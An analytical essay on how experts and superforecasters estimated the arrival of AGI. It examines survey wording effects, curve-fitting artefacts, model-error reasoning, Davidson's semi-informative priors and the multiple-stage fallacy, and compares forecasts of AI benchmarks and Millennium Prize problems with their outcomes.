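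Another question in the same round comes closer to the definition of transformative AI. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to a level that includes agriculture and 11% to the top level, which the institute compares to the rise of humans. These add up to 35% within about fourteen years, compared with 31.5% for superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had given a tenth of that probability to explosive economic growth by 2070, though that was a much narrower test.

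Other forecasters expected arrival sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had fallen from fifty years away to about five by 2025. This puts half the probability within about five years, which is too much to be a small early tail. They also report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031.

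The next table sorts the forecasts by how much probability they gave to early arrival. "Broad" means a forecast gave substantial probability to both near and distant dates. For example, Hadshar reports that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of arrival by 2030 but only 81% by 2100.

| Type | Forecasters | Target | Early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI affirmed by Bostrom | 1% by 2030 |
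| Near zero | AI researchers, 2023 (median) | All occupations | 0% within 10 years |
| Roughly 10% | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions | 10% by 2022 |
| Roughly 10% | AI researchers, 2016 (average) | All tasks | 10% by 2025 |
| Roughly 10% | Cotra's model, 2020 | Affordable computing power | 8% by 2030 |
| Roughly 10% | AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AGI affirmed by Bostrom | 9% by 2030 |
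| Roughly 10% | AI researchers, 2023 (average) | All tasks | 10% by 2027 |
| Broad | Samotsvety, January 2023 | AGI | 31% by 2030 |
| Broad | LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, most panellists agreeing | About 20% by 2039 |

The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. A 10% chance within four years is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance within ten. The 2023 survey appears in two categories because its respondents answered differently when the question changed.

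### How the wording changes the answer

In their surveys, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent fixed-probability or fixed-year questions, about either tasks or occupations. The median answers in 2023, which Adamczewski reports before any curve fitting, show how much the type of question affected responses.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
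| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

On questions about tasks, respondents asked for a date said the chance would reach 10% in five years, while those asked for a probability gave 10% for ten years. The even-odds date was 20 years away for the first group and 40 for the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

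One possible reason for the difference is that fixed-year questions let people answer zero. Someone asked for the chance of arrival within ten years can write 0%, but someone asked when the chance will reach 10% has to name a year, however distant. If this is the reason, fixed-year questions would produce more near-zero answers even among people with the same beliefs. Going by the experiments on interval judgments, fixed-year questions should make distributions less overprecise, and here they did produce a wider spread of dates. But they also moved the forecasts later, which reduced the early tail.

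The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to defend, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Those who answered about occupations had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

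Later writers have mostly repeated the earlier dates, which are those for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported its results for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the figures for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a median chance of 20% for full automation by 2048. The middle half of the individual forecasts ran from 1% to 60%.

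Conditions attached to a question also change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume, for the tasks question only, that science would continue without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom had made a similar request. Someone who thought a war or a strict law might halt AI research would give a higher probability under that assumption than without it. Some modellers of AI progress now go further and assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Their forecasts suit a planner who wants to know how soon AI could arrive, but they overstate the probability that it will arrive that soon.

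### Early tails that come from a fitted curve

The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to people's answers can also distort the early tail. Suppose that one respondent gave the median answers to the fixed-probability question about tasks, a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (The calculations that follow are illustrations.) A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, so it can match any two of these answers exactly but usually not all three. The fitting method chooses k and θ to make this sum as small as possible:

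(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

F(t) is the curve's probability of arrival within t years. The best fit has k of about 1.6 and θ of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.5%, 50.4% and 89.5% at the three points, which is very close to the respondent's answers.

The respondent gave no answer for dates before year five, so the estimate for that period depends on the type of curve. The gamma curve gives a 2.5% chance of arrival within two years. A lognormal curve fitted the same way gives 0.6%, though it matches the three answers less well. A straight line from zero to the 10% point gives 4%.

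A fitted curve can also override an early probability that someone did state. Suppose another respondent sees a small chance of a sudden breakthrough but otherwise expects a long wait, and answers 10% within 5 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 100. The best-fitting gamma curve gives 52% and 88% at the two later points, but only about 1% within 5 years. The fitting method weights an error of nine percentage points equally anywhere on the curve, so the best fit matches the two later answers closely but loses most of the early probability.

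Adamczewski found errors of this kind in the real data. In the worst fits, the curve matched two answers exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. He recommends a different measure of error, which penalises large relative differences near 0% and 100%, and more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The problem therefore probably has little effect on the published averages, but a count of the individuals who gave early arrival a near-zero chance should use their original answers.

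### Asking panellists what other panellists will say

In LEAP's first round, expert panellists predicted what percentage of the panel, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results in late 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario by 2030, although panellists had not given the chance of the scenario itself. The figure seemed to show a large early tail and was disputed.

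The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panellist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because people always disagree about such things. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. If both give the average share they expect, both answer 23%, though the first sees no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". If the second instead gives the most likely share, the answer is 0%, which hides the 23% chance they see of rapid progress. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

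A second complaint was that even the slow scenario was too fast. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A commenter on titotal's post argued that setting the slow scenario this high made the answers hard to interpret. The question asked only which scenario matched best, so panellists who expected less progress could still choose "slow", but their answers would not show how much less they expected.

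The 2026 figures are also evidence that 23% was not a probability. A world with the "rapid" scenario's AI would probably have AGI by the panel's later definition, or be close to it. If experts had given that world a 23% chance by 2030, they should have given AGI well over 20% by 2039. The comparison is loose, because the two rounds used different definitions and took place about nine months apart. The later AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability of a definite event, which is that more than half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. But people may be slow to agree on that, so even a well-calibrated answer could be lower than the chance that AGI will exist by then.

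## Whether a probability near zero could be justified in advance

In 2022, a forecaster who put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 1% or less could cite decades of failed predictions, the abilities that AI systems still lacked, the slow spread of earlier inventions and the rarity of technologies that transform the world. These are all reasons for a low probability, but how low depends on how much the forecaster could trust them and on what the probability would be if they were wrong.

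### The case for a very low probability

Predictions of human-level AI are as old as the field. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, thought ten people could make significant advances in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined the conference and four other cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had earlier collected 95 predicted dates for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The experts disagreed considerably, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

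If such dates carry little information, a sceptic could reasonably ignore another forecast of that kind, but doing so should leave them more uncertain in both directions, not confident that AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. By 2022, the finding was therefore no longer a reason to disregard experts, though the correction didn't show that they were accurate.

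The second argument is that AI systems in 2022 did not keep learning from experience after training and could not reliably carry out long projects. If each gap needed a discovery that nobody knew how to make, eight years was a short time. But forecasters could have known that the need for discoveries was disputed. Some researchers already expected larger models and more training to close many of the gaps, and Cotra's 2020 model was based on the cost of computing power. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a later case in which commentators thought AI agents needed continual learning or a new architecture, but useful coding agents appeared within months without any progress on those problems that he could see. Forecasters in 2022 can't be blamed for not anticipating that case.

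In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even powerful AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly. The history behind this argument was familiar long before 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before wide use. Coding assistants, by contrast, became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

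Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that 40% of US employees were using AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, and electricity took over thirty years to spread from cities to farm households. These figures weaken the comparison with older technologies, but employees can sometimes consult a chatbot without the economy being transformed.

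Slow diffusion is a strong reason to doubt that AI will cause economic upheaval early, but only a weak reason to doubt early capability. Only research organisations would need to adopt AI that sped up research. Slow diffusion also cannot justify the zero probabilities that many AI researchers gave for the automation of every occupation, because their survey excluded adoption.

The most direct way to get a probability near zero is to count past transformations. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two in roughly ten thousand years, the rate is 0.2% per decade. However, this assumes that a transformation was as likely in a year of the Bronze Age as in a year of this century. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, also counted two transformations but assumed that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's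 technological progress. He concluded that AI's annual chance should be below 1 in 130. An annual chance of 1 in 130 adds up to about 7% over ten years. That figure is an upper limit for AI because it covers transformative technologies of every kind, but it is about 35 times the rate from the simple count.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A forecaster who finds these arguments convincing still has to consider that they may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let X be arrival by a certain date, and let A mean that the forecaster's argument is sound. Arrival can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add:

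P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. P(X and A) is therefore P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of arrival if the argument is sound. Doing the same for the flawed case gives the full formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

An argument can establish only the probability of arrival if the argument is sound. Suppose a sceptic's argument implies a 0.1% chance of arrival, the sceptic is 90% confident that it is sound, and the chance would be 10% if it were not. The total is 0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1, or about 1.1%, and nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the sceptic strengthened the argument to rule out arrival completely, but was no more confident in it, the total would fall only to 1%.

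Ord and colleagues developed the formula for physical catastrophes. In their main example, a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. No human argument is reliable enough on its own to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider once spoke of one, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

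An argument may be flawed in its background theory, in the model built on that theory or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and heat flow that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory lacked radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An argument that AI needs several undiscovered ideas could fail as Kelvin's did, without warning, if intelligence needs less than the theory supposes.

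How often such arguments fail is hard to measure. As a proxy, Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of biomedical papers, which they say would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Arguments about the future of a technology are surely less reliable than those papers. Volunteers in the geopolitical tournament described earlier were wrong in 16% of the forecasts in which they claimed certainty. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Even 90% confidence in a sceptical argument was probably generous, and 99.9% was unreasonable.

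### Does the formula prove too much?

The formula needs a value for P(X|not A), and a critic can object that the 10% in the illustration is invented. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate. Changing it to 2% makes the total in the illustration 0.3%, and changing it to 30% makes the total 3.1%. But the sceptic can't avoid choosing a value by leaving the term out, because that amounts to setting it at zero. A sensible value is the probability the forecaster would give on the remaining evidence, without the argument. For arrival by 2030, one candidate was the 9% that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave.

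Another objection, that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it, holds for a forecast of 40% but not for one of 0.1%. Almost any estimate a forecaster would use if the argument were wrong is higher than 0.1%, so doubt raises the overall probability. Doubt likewise lowers a forecast of 99.9%.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula's allowance for flawed arguments gives no reason to act on a far-fetched claim, such as that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reason that nothing connects pencils with the end of the world, so refusing to drop one looks just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. They also accept that very small probabilities can be sound, as those used to run lotteries are. A lottery's odds follow from a mechanism that people have tested many times. No such record supports a tiny probability for transformative AI, and the case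 differs from the pencil's because well-funded organisations were working to build such AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by claiming a minute probability of enormous harm. The paper responds that people who warn of disaster from AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Against a sceptic this response is partly circular, since the two sides disagree about how large the probability is. The paper points out, more persuasively, that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

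New evidence can reduce the allowance for error by providing a second, independent argument for a late arrival, since both arguments must then fail before the forecaster falls back on P(X|not A). If the forecaster is 90% confident in each, the chance that both fail is 1%. However, the four arguments for a low probability are only partly independent. A discovery that made AI much better at research could undermine both the case from missing capabilities and the case from slow diffusion.

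### What decades of failure imply

Davidson's study offers a way to estimate the probability without judging how close AI researchers are to success. He asks what someone should believe if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

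Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated every possible daily chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the outset, and showed that the answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson applied the rule to AI research, which had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance of failing again the next year was 65/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI.

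The rule gives new projects far too high a chance of success. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable efforts. He lists eleven ambitious projects in which a scientific field succeeded, taking a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considers all such comparisons weak, especially the one with mathematics, and settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

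If the first-year chance is 1/N, his standard version gives an annual chance of 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. It works as though the forecaster had already seen N imaginary years of research, one of them successful, and then added the real ones. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, as before, gives a simple result for the next m years:

Chance of success = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20% by 2036, and setting it to 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. With N at 300, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The drop is small because someone who expects a project to take centuries should hardly be surprised when it isn't finished in 64 years.

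The starting date matters mainly to people who began as optimists. The next table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036.

| First-year chance | Start in 5000 BC | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |

One could choose 2000 as the start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, or 5000 BC because people have always tried to save themselves work. The earlier date seems to give the sceptic a near-zero figure whatever the first-year chance, but only by counting ancient years as equal to modern ones. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the central figure for a start in 5000 BC rose from 0.2% to about 3%.

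The definition of a trial makes more difference. Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson did the same with each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers had done, and with each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
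|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, he gave the three definitions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely before 2020. This gave a probability of about 8% that AGI would arrive by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

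The method ignores how capable AI systems already are, which many people consider the most important evidence. Davidson acknowledges that this makes its near-term probabilities too high. For a forecaster who was sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. A reader quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the approach, arguing that there is no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. The 8% depends on subjective choices, and Davidson had not checked the method against older predictions of new technologies.

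A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should apply to other ambitious goals, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had used a similar argument to set an upper limit on the probability. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and the expected number of successes in a decade is below 0.5, the average chance of success must be below 5%. This rules out assigning high probabilities to all ten at once, but it allows probabilities well above 0.1%.

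### Multiplying required steps

A forecaster can also reach a tiny probability by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying the chances. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay from 2023, put the chance of finding the necessary algorithms in time at 60%, of finding a sufficiently fast way to train them at 40%, and of running them for $25 an hour or less at 16%. These three steps bring the probability down to 3.8%, and several more bring it down to 0.4%.

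Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For three steps, the product is P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × P(S₃|S₁ and S₂). The common mistake is to use the unconditional probabilities P(S₂) and P(S₃), which treats the steps as independent.

Suppose that transformative AI needs five advances and that each has a 30% chance of happening within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose that they all depend on whether existing methods keep improving with scale. There is a 20% chance that the methods do, in which case each advance has an 80% chance, and otherwise each has a 17.5% chance. Each advance still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 6.6%, about 27 times higher. After four had happened, a forecaster should give the fifth a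 79% chance, because the first four would be strong evidence that existing methods were still improving with scale.

Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican primaries is a well-known example of this mistake. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. One surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong in August, but Silver's figures for the later stages evidently didn't account for what passing the earlier ones would show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same article, adds that people avoid very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product. If a forecaster sets the probability of each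 of ten steps at four-fifths of its proper value, the product will be about a ninth of what it should be.

In a detailed comment on the 2043 essay, one reader argued that it required too many things to happen at once. Better algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive hardware. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional and already allowed for AI progress speeding up the later steps. This answers the charge that they had assumed independence. The commenter also acknowledged that the essay had considered algorithms much more efficient than the brain, so the disagreement was largely about the numbers. A reader who accepts every number must accept 0.4%, but the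 formula for model error still applies to the whole list.

Listing steps is still useful. Jeff Kaufman defends the practice in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* because it makes people think about what a project involves and helps them avoid underestimating how long it will take. It also needn't produce a low probability. Davidson divided AGI into independent parts while holding the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. This happened because a project with many parts is unlikely to succeed in its first decades, so more of the 25% falls in later ones. A forecaster would have to know that many independent parts were still missing to get a very low figure.

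### Which probabilities were defensible

The table below shows what a forecaster in 2022 would have had to believe to justify four probabilities of AGI by 2030. The second column assumes an argument that rules out arrival if it is sound and leaves a 10% chance if it isn't. The third uses Davidson's formula with calendar years, and gives the time by which someone in 1956 would have given success a 50% chance. The calculations are illustrative.

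| Probability by 2030 | Trust needed in the argument | Time to an even chance, as seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | About 90 years |
| 1% | 90% | About 730 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 7,900 years |
| 0 | 100% | Never |

A forecaster who thought the sceptical arguments no more likely to be right than wrong could still defend 5%. Davidson's preferred first-year chances imply a slightly lower range for these eight years, 0.7% to 4.6%, but counting research or computing power instead of years would raise it.

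The superforecasters' 1% was also defensible, though it required more confidence. It is near the bottom of the same range, but the calculation leaves out the fact that existing systems in 2022 visibly fell well short of AGI. The superforecasters' question also required Nick Bostrom to affirm that AGI existed, which could happen some time after AGI arrived. Without that condition, 1% would have required either giving the sceptical case about 90% credence or assuming that, if the case was wrong, the probability was still well below the AI experts' estimate.

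To justify 0.1%, a forecaster needed either 99% confidence in a disputed argument or a belief that AI would take millennia to build. Neither was reasonable for a capability that a large and growing field was trying to build. The same figure could be reasonable for a much closer date, such as the end of 2023, or for a target that required AI to be invented, widely adopted and visible in economic statistics by 2030. Few people have practice at telling 0.1% from 1%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommended giving even seasoned professionals exercises in judging probabilities below 1% before asking them about extreme risks.

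A probability of zero was defensible only as a rounded figure. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because updating multiplies the starting figure and any multiple of zero is zero. Many of the researchers who wrote 0% for the automation of every occupation within ten years may have meant "less than half a percent". On a question that set adoption aside, even that answer required close to 95% confidence in an argument that ruled out such automation, if the researcher would have put the chance at 10% without the argument.

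## How forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Many forecasting questions about AI from 2022 onward now have known outcomes. Forecasters gave too little probability to several achievements in mathematics and to high scores on tests of AI ability. Most one-year forecasts of 2025 test scores were much more accurate, and some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred.

### Four AI questions from the 2022 tournament

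The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts between June and October, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Four of these concerned tests of AI ability. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes.

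| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be the product of the figures in each column, about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts. Those products make the forecasts look far worse than they were. (The calculations here and in the next two paragraphs are illustrations.)

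Like the linked advances described earlier, all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose a forecaster saw a 10% chance of very fast progress, and gave each outcome an 80% chance if that happened and a 2% chance otherwise. Each outcome would then have an overall chance of nearly 10%, close to the superforecasters' average. The chance of all four would be about 4%, but multiplying their separate chances would give only 0.01%.

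A product of four probabilities is also small for well-calibrated forecasters. The figures in the table are best read as the chance of a result at least that high or that early, since any exact exam score is improbable. Someone whose median was exactly right on all four questions would have given each outcome 50%, for a product of only 6%. Even if the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. If the questions were so closely linked that they amounted to one, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 10% of the time. The superforecasters' record is therefore real evidence that they underrated AI progress, but much weaker evidence than 0.003% suggests. The experts' record is weak evidence of any error.

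### The same forecasters on green technology

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

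Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did, both in AI and in hydrogen and carbon capture. This made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so the superforecasters weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but they may also have benefited from a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

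Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. More than a third of those who answered each question also gave a usable 80% interval.

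| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
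| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Overall, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80% and more than double the finance chiefs' 36%. The share was 81% for the five tests of AI ability and 65% for revenue and public concern.

These results are the best evidence that people can give intervals of about the right width for AI progress, but they cover only seven outcomes. The forecasters looked only a year ahead and could see recent scores on every test. They were volunteers, and those who chose to add an interval may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld result is less certain than the others because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the share of intervals that contained the outcome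 may have been calculated using the earlier figure.

The forecasters' largest error was about revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this doesn't fully explain the error, because tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

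Forecasters can also react too strongly to news. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast rose to about 10% above the eventual result.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median estimates of the 277 experts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter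 gave 10% or less.

Panellists with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low estimates tended to argue that such problems need new concepts, which language models could not supply. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to them.

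On 8 September 2026, almost exactly a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by an internal AI system, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the system proved that a smooth flow can break down, answering a question mathematicians had asked for about 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started the system on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems only a week earlier. It quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of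 prime numbers.

These results don't automatically settle the panel's question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) resolves it "yes" if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians who specialise in the problem vote on whether the help was substantial, meaning that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The question resolves "no" if the institute has made no such report by the deadline. The first deadline is 31 December 2027.

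The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and it defended the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations. The institute has not yet declared either problem solved under its prize rules. A lenient judge might already count the update as a report that a solution exists, while a strict one would wait for a formal decision.

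A judge who applied the prize rules strictly might have to wait past the first deadline to count a solution. The rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, then stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if the two years began when OpenAI released its proof in September 2026, they would not end until September 2028. The 2027 question could therefore resolve "no" even though AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

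Some panellists took account of this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, one of Murphy's co-authors, explains that it led him to give only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under the two-year rule, a solution has to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030, so Mayland must have thought there was at least a 40% chance of a solution by the end of 2028. His 2% for 2027 therefore doesn't measure how capable he expected AI to be.

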